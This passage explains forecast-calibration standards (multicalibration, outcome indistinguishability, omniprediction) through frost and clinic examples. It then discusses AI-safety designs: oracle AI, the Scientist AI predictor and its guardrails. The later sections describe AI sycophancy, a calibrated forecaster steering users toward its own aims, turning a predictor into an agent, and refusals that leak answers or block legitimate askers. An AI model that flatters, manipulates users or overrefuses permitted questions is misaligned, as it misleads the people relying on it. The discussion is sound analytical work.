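To find such rules, the algorithm needs a *weak agnostic learner* for C. If some rule in C labels, say, 70% of cases correctly, a weak learner only has to find one that labels 51% correctly. Gopalan, Kalai and their co-authors use such a learner to build a predictor that works for every user with a convex Lipschitz loss.

The guarantee also holds against weighted sums of rules in C, though the excess grows with the total weight. It can hold within subgroups too. Suppose a predictor is multicalibrated for decision trees of depth five, and a tree of depth two can pick out a clinic's patients. If that group isn't too small, the clinic does nearly as well with the predictor as with any tree of depth three fitted to its own patients. For the crop, a forecaster can divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals and give a probability for each, and the growers can then work out an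 approximate mean or median.

An omnipredictor can also do much better than its benchmark. Suppose patients are equally likely to have symptom A only, symptom B only, both or neither. The disease is present in all patients with only B, in 2% of those with A (with or without B), and in none of those with neither. Any weighted sum of the two symptoms has an average absolute error of at least 25%. But a multicalibrated predictor has to separate the patients with only B from the rest, so a user who rounds its forecasts to 0 or 1 is wrong about only 1% of patients.

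### Where multicalibration is not enough

The first two steps of the argument need a loss that is convex and changes gradually. Gopalan, Kalai and their co-authors use an example with three bits to show what can go wrong when the loss lacks these properties. Each bit is 0 or 1 at random, and the event happens when the number of ones is even. Knowing even two of the bits doesn't help predict the event. If the benchmark class consists of weighted sums of the bits, always forecasting 0.5 is therefore perfectly multicalibrated.

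The rule "predict the event when at least two bits are 1" is right whenever one or two bits are 1, which is six times out of eight, so its error rate is 1/4. A user who sees only the constant forecast can't get an error rate below 1/2. The rule compares a weighted sum of the bits with a cutoff, but it isn't itself a weighted sum. So a predictor that is multicalibrated for a class of scores isn't necessarily an omnipredictor for the yes/no rules made by putting cutoffs on those scores.

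Non-convex losses fail for the same reason. A user might submit a score and lose 1 if its sign is wrong and nothing if it is right. Averaging a score of −0.1 with a score of 0.3 can then turn a right answer into a wrong one. For this user, the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5 has a loss of 1/4, and the constant forecast again has a loss of 1/2.

### Real and simulated outcomes

The argument from multicalibration depends on the losses being convex, and it doesn't make very clear why fairness between groups should help anyone make decisions. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more direct argument. It uses the simulated outcomes ŷ from the definition of decision calibration, which are drawn from the forecast probabilities. The forecasts are therefore the true probabilities of the simulated outcomes, so nobody can do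 better in the simulation than by best responding to the forecasts.

The proof moves from the real world to the simulated one and back again. For any loss ℓ and any benchmark rule c:

1. The real loss of the best response is close to its simulated loss: E[ℓ(δ_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(δ_ℓ(p(x)), ŷ)] + ε₁.
2. The simulated loss of the best response is no more than the simulated loss of the benchmark rule: E[ℓ(δ_ℓ(p(x)), ŷ)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), ŷ)].
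3. The simulated loss of the benchmark rule is close to its real loss: E[ℓ(c(x), ŷ)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε₂.

Together these make p an omnipredictor with tolerance ε₁ + ε₂. The middle step holds for any predictor, by the definition of a best response, so only the other two need conditions.

The first step holds if the real and simulated losses of each user's best response differ by at most ε₁. This condition, called *decision outcome indistinguishability* (decision OI), follows from calibration. The third step requires the real and simulated losses of each benchmark rule to differ by at most ε₂. This condition, called *hypothesis outcome indistinguishability* (hypothesis OI), follows from *multiaccuracy*, which requires the forecasts to be right on average over each group or test function in a collection. In symbols, |E[f(x)(y − p(x))]| must be small for every function f in the collection.

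The *stake* of an action a is the extra amount that a user loses under a if the event happens, ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0). The simulated loss minus the real loss is the average of (p(x) − y) times the stake of the chosen action. The gardener loses 2 for covering her beds whether or not frost comes, so the stake of covering is 0. The stake of leaving them open is 10. For her, decision OI means that the forecasts are right on average over the nights when she leaves the beds open. Hypothesis OI for the rule "cover when the sky is clear" means that they are right on average over the cloudy nights, when the rule leaves the beds open.

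The table shows what happens when either condition fails. An *erratic forecaster* gives 0.8 on every clear night, 0.25 on eight of the cloudy nights and 0 on the other 72. Both cloudy-night frosts come on nights with a forecast of 0. These forecasts are right on average for both clear and cloudy nights, but they are not calibrated. The losses are the gardener's totals over the hundred nights.

| Forecaster | Best response, real loss | Best response, simulated loss | "Cover when clear", simulated loss | "Cover when clear", real loss |
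|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-informed (0.8 or 0.025) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Base-rate (0.18 every night) | 180 | 180 | 184 | 60 |
| Erratic | 76 | 56 | 60 | 60 |

From the base-rate forecasts, the gardener can calculate exactly what her best response will cost. But these forecasts overestimate the number of frosts on cloudy nights, which makes a very good rule look slightly worse than doing nothing. The erratic forecasts give the right cost for the rule but understate the cost of acting on the forecasts, because the gardener leaves her beds open on the two nights with an unexpected frost.

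Gopalan, Hu and their co-authors combine the two conditions into *loss outcome indistinguishability* (loss OI), which requires only that the benchmark rule's loss minus the best response's loss be about the same in both worlds. If decision OI and hypothesis OI hold with tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, loss OI holds with tolerance ε₁ + ε₂. Loss OI alone guarantees omniprediction, because the difference can't be negative in the simulated world.

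### Decision indistinguishability and decision calibration

Decision OI is weaker than decision calibration because it tests each user's loss only with that user's own best response. When the forecast is 0.3 but frost comes on one night in ten, the gardener spends money needlessly. Decision OI therefore misses this error, while decision calibration detects it by testing her loss with the vineyard owner's rule.

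Loss OI also detects the same error, in a different way. If the benchmark class contains the rule "never cover", the forecasts imply a loss of 3 for that rule, but its actual loss is 1, so hypothesis OI fails. The benchmark class plays the role that other users' decision rules play in decision calibration, and it can include rules that use the features of a case, which decision calibration doesn't consider.

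### What calibration and multiaccuracy can do together

A predictor that is calibrated and also multiaccurate for C has *calibrated multiaccuracy*. This is weaker than multicalibration because it requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group, but not calibrated there. Gopalan and colleagues show that it still guarantees loss OI for the losses that people minimise in linear regression, logistic regression and other *generalised linear models*. For these losses, the stake of an action is proportional to the action, so the functions on which the forecasts must be right are just the rules in C.

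With other losses, the stake may be a more complicated function of the action, and the forecaster has to ensure multiaccuracy for a larger collection. If C consists of yes/no rules, the collection hardly grows, and calibrated multiaccuracy for C is enough for every bounded loss, convex or not. The three-bit puzzle arose because the forecaster had checked the weighted sums but not the yes/no rules built from them. Among the cases with at least two ones, the event happens three times out of four, so a constant forecast of 0.5 is not multiaccurate for that group.

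Calibrated multiaccuracy also appears to need less computation than multicalibration. The algorithm alternates between correcting the forecasts on some function where they are wrong on average and recalibrating them. Both steps lower the squared error, so the algorithm must soon stop. If the weak learner always finds a rule whose correlation with the errors is at least σ, the algorithm calls it on the order of 1/σ² times, while the best known bound for multicalibration is of order 1/(α²σ⁴). If σ and α are both 0.1, that is 100 calls instead of a million, ignoring constants. In preliminary experiments, an implementation with fewer than 100 lines of code matched the best linear model fitted separately to each loss, and sometimes beat it.

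Multicalibration is stronger than calibrated multiaccuracy for the same C, but it doesn't guarantee loss OI for every convex loss. The puzzle shows this too, when the benchmark rule is the number of ones minus the number of zeros, divided by three, and the loss is the fourth power of the distance between the action and the outcome. If the forecast is always 0.5, the rule has a simulated loss of 1.76 and a real loss of 2.20. A user who best responds loses 0.06, far less than the rule, so omniprediction holds. But the forecasts understate the rule's loss, because the stake of its action involves products of all three bits.

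### Benchmarks that change with the forecast

In the definition of omniprediction, the user compares the forecasts with a single benchmark rule applied to every case. A doctor might instead trust the forecast when it is extreme and consider the patient's age when it is near 0.2. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, define a stronger standard that covers this. A predictor is a *swap omnipredictor* if it satisfies the omniprediction inequality even when an adversary picks a different loss from L and a different rule from C for each forecast value v:

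average over v of E[ℓ_v(δ_{ℓ_v}(v), y) | p(x) = v] ≤ average over v of min over c in C of E[ℓ_v(c(x), y) | p(x) = v] + ε.

The name comes from swap regret, in which the comparison can depend on what the user did. Here it can depend on both that and the features of the case.

This standard requires something like multicalibration. Suppose that, among the cases with forecast v, some function c has positive covariance with the outcome. Adding a small multiple of c(x) to v, with c(x) centred to average zero over those cases, then reduces the squared error. If the benchmark class contains such adjusted rules, an adversary can choose one for those cases and beat the forecast. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold prove that swap omniprediction is equivalent to a swap version of multicalibration, and that this version is essentially the same as the ordinary one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm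 already achieves the swap version.

A multicalibrated predictor therefore protects the doctor who combines the forecast with her own information, as long as her rules are in the benchmark class and her loss is convex and changes gradually. Decision calibration did not protect such users. For ordinary omniprediction, every known construction relied on some form of multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy, but neither the equivalence nor any other result had shown whether an omnipredictor must satisfy such a condition.

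### An omnipredictor can be wrong on average

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) shows that an omnipredictor doesn't have to be multicalibrated, multiaccurate or even calibrated. Its average forecast may be far from the overall frequency of the event.

The proof starts from the observation that if q is an omnipredictor, and another predictor r lies between q and the true probability in every case, then r is also an omnipredictor. For example, on a night when the true probability of frost is 0.5 and q is 0.1, raising the forecast to 0.3 takes it past the gardener's threshold of 0.2, so she covers her beds, as she would if she knew the true probability. The forecast is still below the vineyard owner's threshold of 0.6, so she carries on as before. Moving a forecast towards the true probability can only cross thresholds between the old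 forecast and the true probability, and each crossing changes a user's action for the better, so no user's expected loss can rise.

Casacuberta and her co-authors prove this for all losses with a geometric argument. Let h(v) be a user's expected loss when the forecast v is also the true probability. This function is concave, so its graph lies below each of its tangents. If the true probability is instead p*, the user's expected loss is the height at p* of the tangent to h at v. Moving v towards p* lowers that height. For squared error, h(v) = v(1 − v). If the true probability is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.52 for a forecast of 0.2, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8.

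The errors of an omnipredictor may cancel out on average, with some forecasts too high and others too low. Suppose we correct only the forecasts that are too low. The new forecasts lie between the old ones and the truth, so the new predictor is still an omnipredictor, but its remaining errors are all overestimates.

Suppose frost comes when an odd number of several random bits are 1. Each benchmark rule can look at only one bit, which doesn't help predict frost, so a forecast of 0.5 every night is perfectly multicalibrated and therefore an omnipredictor. The true probability is always 0 or 1. Suppose one forecaster raises the forecast to 1 before every frost, and another lowers it to 0 before every frost-free night. Both leave it at 0.5 otherwise. The table shows how the vineyard owner fares each night on average if protection costs her 6 and a frost costs her 10.

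| Forecasts | Average forecast | Frequency of frost | Loss she expects | Loss she incurs | Loss with the best benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 before frost, otherwise 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 before frost, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

She never does worse than the benchmark, as omniprediction guarantees. But with the last forecaster she sets aside only half the money she needs. She could also do better by learning to read 0.5 as "frost", since it appears only on frost nights. Neither forecaster is a swap omnipredictor, because on the nights with a forecast of 0.5, some users would do better with a constant action than by best responding to the forecast.

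Casacuberta and colleagues show that, for almost any reasonable benchmark class, a predictor can be an omnipredictor for all convex Lipschitz losses even though its average forecast is wrong by at least 0.25. Their result requires only a yes/no function of the features that no rule in the class can predict noticeably better than chance. A counting argument shows that such functions exist when the rules have short descriptions.

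The skewed forecasters in these examples are artificial. They have to know the hidden pattern to correct half of their errors, and someone who knew it would presumably correct the other half too. The usual training methods make a predictor at least approximately calibrated. The result matters to a user who has been promised only omniprediction. A clinic can rely on that promise when it chooses treatments, but not when it sets its budget.

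Loss OI rules out such errors. Casacuberta and her co-authors prove that it implies both decision OI and hypothesis OI if the user has a *neutral action*, one with the same loss whatever happens, and the benchmark class contains every constant action. Covering the beds is neutral for the gardener, so the rule "always cover" has the same loss in the real and simulated worlds. If loss OI holds with tolerance ε for this rule, the real and simulated losses of her best response therefore differ by at most ε. This is decision OI, and it lets her work out her average loss in advance. For any other rule, loss OI and decision OI together limit the difference between its real and simulated losses to 2ε, which is hypothesis OI. The rule "never cover" has a stake of 10 every night, so the average forecast can be off by at most ε/5.

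A user without a neutral action can usually get one by subtracting a fixed amount from the loss whenever the event happens, which changes no decisions. So loss OI is essentially calibrated multiaccuracy, with the calibration and the groups suited to the losses in question. It requires forecasts that are right on average when weighted by the stakes of the users' actions, but not a low ECE. Casacuberta and her co-authors suggest that algorithms which achieve omniprediction through loss OI may do more than omniprediction requires. The clinic with a budget to set needs that extra work to be able to use the forecasts.

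## Should an AI answer leave the decision to the asker?

In all the standards described so far, the forecaster states probabilities and the users, who know their own stakes, choose what to do. A weather service has little choice about this, because it publishes one forecast for a whole region. A question-answering AI deals with one person at a time and could ask what that person stands to lose. Its designers have to decide whether it should give only a probability or tailor its answer to the asker.

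### The case for stopping at a probability

*Loss-agnostic prediction* means making forecasts without assuming what the user wants, so that the user's loss is considered only when they choose an action. Gopalan and colleagues proposed this as a general principle for machine learning in their 2021 paper on omnipredictors. In one of their examples, the probability that someone has an infectious disease can help decide both whether that person should go out for a stroll and whether they should go to work in a nursing home, though the stakes are very different. The same probability can also inform decisions about treatments that don't exist yet.

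Researchers in AI safety had reached a similar design earlier, for a different reason. They feared that a very capable system with badly chosen goals could do enormous harm, and wanted to limit what it could do. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, and found that even this narrow design is hard to control. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, distinguishes oracles from *genies*, which carry out commands, and *sovereigns*, which act on goals of their own. According to another set of notes on the book, *From Superintelligence*, one advantage of an oracle is that it needs to understand less about what people intend. The notes also mention oracles that give only yes/no answers or probabilities.

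In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a research plan for a system called *Scientist AI*. One part of the system generates theories that explain its data. Another takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Every query is supposed to have exactly one correct probability, so the system has no freedom to pick an answer for its effect on the world. The plan also avoids the problem of writing down the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case, which Bengio and colleagues think may be unsolvable.

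Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the newest version of the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor honest if its outputs are "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Training uses a fixed collection of records and never rewards the predictor for what people do after reading its answers. Any part of the system that chooses actions is in separate code that people can inspect.

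Leaving the decision to the asker is attractive because people who disagree with the designers about what matters can still use the answers. They also don't have to reveal their aims to a system that might exploit them.

### What the formal standards add

The Scientist AI predictor is designed to give the exact probability that its data and prior assumptions imply. The 2026 paper claims that the predictor would approach this probability as computing power grows, but leaves the errors of a finite system for later work. Any real system will have such errors, and the three standards describe what users can rely on despite them.

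They also give a precise sense in which one answer can serve people with opposed aims. Suppose a maker of ice wine, who needs frozen grapes, can hire pickers for 2 a night and gains 10 if they are there when frost comes. She hopes for frost and the gardener fears it, but both should pay when its probability is above 0.2. If the forecast is 0.3 but frost comes on only one night in ten, both pay 2 a night for something worth 1 on average. Neither benefits from a forecast that leans towards what she hopes or fears.

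Decision calibration for K actions covers every loss function with K actions, so for each user it also covers a user whose losses have the opposite sign. U-calibration has the same symmetry because it covers all bounded losses. An omnipredictor for convex losses lacks this symmetry, since reversing the sign of a convex loss usually makes it non-convex.

This promise concerns each person's own use of the forecast, so it doesn't mean that everyone gains when everyone has it. An accurate forecast of which houses will be empty tonight would help the police plan patrols, but it would also help burglars.

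Zhao and colleagues suggest that providers advertise the class of losses they cover. The provider of a skin-lesion model might state on its label that the model covers seven diagnoses and any user with up to three actions, with a tolerance of 0.01, for patients like those in the test data. The screening clinic from the earlier example has three actions, so it would see that it qualifies. Its longest list of losses has length 5, so its average loss would be within 0.05 per patient of what it expects. Over 1,000 patients, the difference would be at most the loss from 50 referrals. A clinic with a fourth option would see that the guarantee does not cover it.

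The label on an omnipredictor would also have to include the benchmark class, so a clinic could tell whether a model of its own might beat the forecasts by more than the stated tolerance.

### The case for fitting the answer to the asker

A gardener who is told "cover the beds" doesn't have to compare a probability with a ratio of losses. She may only want to know what to do, just as most patients want to know which treatment to choose. If a system knows her stakes, it can recommend an action, and its designers can focus on the errors that would harm her most.

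*Decision-focused learning* does this during training. It fits a model to the losses from the decisions people will make with it, instead of a general measure such as squared error. This helps when a model can't capture everything. Suppose that frost comes on 18 of 100 nights and that a very simple model can use only one signal, the sky or the wind:

| Signal | Forecasts | Squared error | Gardener's total loss | Vineyard owner's total loss |
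|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.34 on 50 clear nights, 0.02 on 50 cloudy nights | 0.122 | 110 | 180 |
| Wind | 0.8 on 5 still nights, 0.15 on the other 95 | 0.127 | 150 | 170 |

A designer who minimises squared error will choose the sky, which is useless to the vineyard owner because the forecast never reaches her threshold of 0.6. A designer who knows the model is for her will choose the wind and save her 10. The wind model would cost the gardener 40 more than the sky model.

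The conflict arises only because the model can use just one signal. A good model that used both could match the lower figure in each column, and an omnipredictor must come within its tolerance of those figures if the benchmark class contains both rules. Decision-focused learning is therefore most useful when the designers know the user and lack the data or computing power to serve everyone.

The 2025 Scientist AI paper raises a safety objection to something similar. According to the paper, a classifier trained on log-likelihood has no goals, but one that puts twice as much weight on one class as on another "does have a preference". If frosty nights count double and the true probability of frost is p, the report that minimises the training loss is 2p/(1 + p), so a true probability of 0.3 is reported as 0.46. Someone who acts whenever the report is above 0.5 acts whenever the true probability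 is above one third, which is right if missing a frost is twice as bad as a false alarm. But the gardener treats the report as the true probability, so she starts covering her beds when the chance of frost is actually 0.11.

This kind of preference isn't obviously dangerous. It concerns which errors to avoid, and a model trained on old weather records can't improve its score by making frost more likely. Anyone who knows the weighting can also undo it, since a report of q corresponds to a probability of q/(2 − q). Training that rewards a model for how people respond to its answers is more worrying, because the model could then improve its score by influencing them. The 2026 paper requires training to depend only on fixed data and prior assumptions. Read literally, this rules out both the weighting and the reward for people's responses.

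A designer can avoid the problem by asking about stakes after the forecast is ready. Suppose the gardener says that covering the beds costs 2 and a frost would cost 10. A few lines of ordinary code can then recommend covering them, because the forecast probability of frost, 0.3, exceeds the ratio of those costs, 0.2. She gets a recommendation even though the predictor used no information about her. This arrangement fits the Scientist AI design, which already separates prediction from choice. The two views conflict only when the asker's stakes affect the forecast.

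### A stated confidence threshold

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose a simple way for an asker to state the stakes. They argue that language models keep making things up partly because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

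Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for the middle value, apparently a slip.)

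Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 95% likely to be right on 60 of them and 60% likely to be right on the other 40. The table compares the expected scores of three policies:

| Threshold | Penalty | Answer everything | Answer only the 60 | Follow the stated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81 | 57 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62 | 54 | 62 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −90 | 30 | 30 |

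If nobody states the threshold, the designers must choose one policy, and it will serve some askers badly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a single model can be the best at every threshold, but only if the question states the threshold. The idea behind omniprediction is similar, perhaps because Adam Kalai was an author of both papers.

These scores translate exactly into the losses used in decision calibration. Subtracting each score from 1 and multiplying the result by 1 − t gives a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and 1 − t for abstaining with "I don't know". The confidence calibration guarantee covers users with these losses. So if a model is confidence calibrated and follows the threshold, every such asker can predict their average score, and none of them would do better with a different threshold.

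An asker can choose the threshold t by comparing a right answer and a wrong answer with no answer. If a right answer would save an hour and a wrong one would waste nine, t should be 0.9. The model never has to state a probability, and testers can check its behaviour by counting right and wrong answers at different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. If the model's answers are consistent, an asker can still find its confidence to within 0.01 by asking the same question at seven thresholds, each chosen to halve the remaining range.

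But this scheme penalizes all wrong answers equally. For example, a patient's lesion could have probability 0.5 of being a mole, 0.1 of being a wart and 0.4 of being a melanoma. A perfect model would output "mole" at a threshold of 0.45 and "I don't know" at 0.75. Neither answer indicates that the doctor should order a biopsy, though a biopsy has a loss of 2 and skipping it has an expected loss of 4. Kalai and colleagues accept that their method ignores the size of errors. They considered penalties based on real harm but judged them impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the group of users.

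### Who chooses the outcomes?

A forecast can be neutral about losses and still reflect somebody's values, because somebody chose which outcomes it covers. Suppose a patient with a throat tumour asks about two treatments, and the true probabilities (invented for this example) are:

| Treatment | Dies within five years | Survives but cannot speak | Survives and can speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
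| Radiotherapy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

If this patient's loss is 10 for dying and 3 for surviving without speech, the expected loss is 3 for surgery and 2.15 for radiotherapy. A system that reports only the chances of survival gives 0.85 for surgery and 0.80 for radiotherapy. Both figures are correct, but they lead the patient to choose surgery, the worse treatment for them. This problem can't be detected with any of the three standards, because they all take the list of outcomes as given. Full calibration lets a user combine outcomes on the list, but not split one into outcomes the list omits.

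In the Scientist AI design, the asker names the outcome, so the person whose values count makes that choice. But a patient who has never heard that surgery can affect speech won't ask about it. The system could suggest outcomes, though its designers would then have to decide which ones to mention. The wording of an outcome can also involve a judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as a "serious" side effect before anyone can give its probability.

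The 2026 paper records disputed value judgements as things people said. Its training data would contain the statement that a certain person called torture wrong, rather than the claim that torture is wrong. The paper claims accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false. If the patient asks whether surgery is worth it, such a system might estimate how many doctors would say yes, but it would leave the judgement to the patient. That would satisfy a defender of loss-agnostic answers, but it might not satisfy the patient.

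To test how much the list of outcomes affects decisions, researchers could give people facing the same choice different lists, all with accurate probabilities. If their decisions often change with the list, a provider should have to justify its list as carefully as its probabilities.

A full forecast for an open-ended question is too long to read. A forecast of someone's birthday has 365 entries, and there is no limit to the possible titles of a dissertation. Kalai and colleagues add that a correct answer may have exponentially many phrasings, and that even one probability can sound absurd, such as being 1/365 certain of a date. A readable answer has to leave out most of the forecast. The system can give its most likely answer with a confidence, which suits askers who will either accept it or look elsewhere. It can give the probability of one event that the asker names, which suits the doctor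 if she asks about melanoma. It could also keep the full forecast for software to consult, so that people see only the part that affects their decision.

### Askers who cannot state their stakes

Many gardeners couldn't say what a frost would cost them, and fewer would divide the cost of covering by that figure to find their threshold. This is a serious objection to answering with a bare probability, but a system that fits its answer to the asker also needs to know what a frost would cost. If covering the beds costs 2 and a frost would cost the gardener 10, but she says 5, the system will put her threshold at 0.4 instead of 0.2. At a forecast of 0.3 it will tell her to leave the beds open, and she will lose 3 on average instead of 2.

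The system can do the arithmetic without knowing anyone's stakes. At a forecast of 0.3, it can advise users to cover the beds if a frost would cost them more than about 3.3 times as much as covering. A frost costs the gardener 5 times as much as protection, the nursery owner 20 times as much, and the vineyard owner less than twice as much. All three would choose correctly, even with only a rough idea of their own ratio.

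Alternatively, the system could assume typical stakes and recommend one action to everyone. Whether this is better than giving a probability depends on how often people misuse probabilities and how much their stakes differ. Suppose nine gardeners and one vineyard owner receive a forecast of 0.3. If the system tells them all to protect their plants, the gardeners choose correctly, but the vineyard owner pays 6 to avoid an expected loss of 3, so the group loses 3 more than necessary. If the system gives them the probability and each picks the wrong action with probability m, a mistake costs each gardener 1 and the vineyard owner 3, so the group loses an average of 12m more than necessary. The recommendation is better only if people choose wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

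With one gardener, one nursery owner and one vineyard owner, the figure rises to 46%, which is nearly as bad as tossing a coin. Researchers could measure both the error rate and the spread of stakes for a real group of askers. The answer will probably differ between subjects, because stakes vary more among people who ask whether to change careers than among people who ask how long to boil an egg.

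### Flattery and manipulation

A system that knows what people want may tell them what they want to hear. The 2026 Scientist AI paper lists this behavior, called *sycophancy*, among the current failures of language models, and warns that vulnerable people can be harmed when a model endorses their dangerous beliefs or plans. It attributes sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the rater.

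However, an asker's stakes differ from their wishes. A system given a threshold of 0.9 can infer that a mistake would be serious, but not which answer the asker hopes for. A full table of losses reveals more, because it shows which outcomes would hurt the asker. It also makes manipulation easier. Someone who knows that the gardener's threshold is 0.2 can change her decision by reporting 0.19 instead of 0.21, an error so small that she would need thousands of nights to detect it.

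Keeping stakes from the system isn't a complete defence, because people reveal their hopes in the way they ask. Someone who asks "My cough is probably nothing, isn't it?" shows which answer they hope for without stating a loss function. Withholding the stakes also doesn't stop a forecaster with its own aims, which can sometimes steer users while remaining calibrated.

Computing the forecast before the system reads the stakes is a stronger protection, and a tester can check whether it works by asking the same question many times with different stakes and hopes and comparing the probabilities. The forecasts should agree, because the chance of frost doesn't depend on what the gardener would like. However, stakes can be evidence. A person who is ready to pay for a helicopter probably owns a vineyard, and vineyards may get more or less frost than the average garden. The tester should therefore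 state the location and any other relevant facts in every version of the question.

### Askers who mean harm

Loss-agnostic forecasts are meant to be useful to everyone, including people with terrible aims. The literature on oracles recognised this early. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a chapter by Armstrong, grants that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively, and *From Superintelligence* notes that an oracle gives its operator power and offers only weak protection against foolish use. The 2025 Scientist AI paper gives examples of misuse, such as designing bioweapons and writing propaganda to swing an election.

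Restricting an AI's output to probabilities does little to stop a user from getting a plan from it. The user can propose a thousand plans, ask for each one's chance of success, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. The same paper warns that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with some goal would do and then doing it.

Scientist AI also uses its predictor as a *guardrail*, which estimates the harm an answer might cause and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026), which places Scientist AI within a wider set of controls, adds intermediate options, such as sending a risky action to a person for approval or switching to a safer fallback.

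A guardrail brings values back into the system, because somebody has to define harm and set the limit. In the 2026 version, the system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the *log-odds* of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a fixed amount compared with giving no answer. Suppose the limit is 0.5. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the probability from 30% to 40% raises the log-odds by only 0.44, so the system gives it, even though it adds ten times as much to the probability of harm. There may be good reasons for such a rule, but it reflects a value judgment about which increases in risk are acceptable.

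Refusals can also reveal the answer. If a system says when a mixture of chemicals is harmless and refuses only when it is explosive, the refusal is as informative as a warning. Refusing every question about whether a mixture is explosive avoids this, but it keeps the answer from firefighters as well as arsonists. Asking users about their aims would distinguish the two only if the arsonists told the truth.

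A provider that withholds some answers also has to recheck its published guarantees. Forecasts of 0.3 may be right on average across two equally large groups of cases if the event happens in 10% of one group and 50% of the other. If the guardrail blocks the second group, the forecasts that users still receive are three times the actual rate.

The 2026 paper's safety argument covers only harm that originates in the predictor and explicitly excludes deliberate misuse. Useful evidence on misuse would come from trials comparing what people can achieve with probabilities alone, with full recommendations, and with neither. If probabilities help a determined attacker nearly as much as a written plan does, leaving the decision to the asker offers little protection, and the provider has to rely on refusals and limits on who has access.

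## Which losses one predictor can serve, and how much data it takes

A provider who advertises which users a model can serve must be able to check the claim. For decision calibration with K actions, d outcomes and a tolerance of ε, the number of cases needed grows only like K³d²/ε², so collecting the data looks feasible. But a computer must also search the data for the user whom the forecasts mislead most, and this search can take far longer than collecting the data. For omniprediction, the main limit is how abruptly users' losses change with the forecast.

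### Searching for the most misled user

When a user chooses between two actions, the forecasts that lead to one of them lie on one side of a flat surface, in a region called a *half-space*. To audit a predictor, a computer has to find the half-space that exposes the largest errors. With three outcomes, the forecasts lie in a triangle and the surface is a line across it. A line can divide 1,000 forecasts in about half a million ways, so a computer can try them all. With ten outcomes, there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways, which is too many for a computer to try.

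There is probably no shortcut for the audit. Gopalan and colleagues prove, in the same 2024 paper that shows how hard it is to test full calibration, that the audit is as hard as *agnostically learning half-spaces*. In that problem, an algorithm receives points with yes/no labels and must predict the labels better than chance whenever some half-space does so, even if no half-space gets them all right. In an audit, the differences between outcomes and forecasts serve as the labels. Daniely showed in 2016 that no algorithm can agnostically learn half-spaces in polynomial time, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to refute random logical formulas.

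Zhao and colleagues described decision calibration as efficient, but their theorem bounds only the number of cases needed. The hardness result applies as the number of outcomes grows, so it doesn't rule out auditing a model with three or four diagnoses. For a model with a thousand categories, an audit that finds no violation is weak evidence that none exists.

As an alternative, Gopalan and colleagues propose *projected smooth calibration* for users who ask whether the outcome belongs to some group, such as whether a photograph shows an animal. Checking every group with every sharp cutoff ("among the cases where the forecast of an animal is above 0.45") is as hard as learning half-spaces. Projected smooth calibration instead gives each case a weight that changes gradually with the group's forecast probability. If a predictor satisfies this condition, its forecasts for every group are close,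 on average, to those of some perfectly calibrated yes/no predictor.

The audit needs time and data of order d^(C/α), where α is the tolerated error and C is a constant. Even if C were 1, ten outcomes (d = 10) and an error of 0.1 would require 10¹⁰ steps, and halving the error would square that number. The method is therefore tractable only in that the time and data it needs are polynomial in d for fixed α. Gopalan and colleagues also prove, under a similar assumption, that no algorithm can be polynomial in both d and 1/α.

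The guarantee also does not ensure that the calibrated predictors for "animal" and "cat" fit together into a single forecast. Errors close to a user's sharp cutoff can still harm that user, because the gradual weights blur them.

### Losses that depend on an amount

Some outcomes are amounts, such as the number of days a patient stays in hospital. The forecast is then a whole distribution, and forecasters often check its percentiles. Half of all stays should be shorter than the forecast median, 90% should be shorter than the 90th percentile, and so on. This check can miss serious errors. Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients and reserves a place in a rehabilitation ward for anyone more likely than not to stay over six days:

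| Group | Forecast (evenly spread) | Actual stays (evenly spread) | Forecast chance of over 6 days | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 10 days | 5 to 10 days | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 to 12 days | 2 to 7 days | 0.6 | 0.2 |

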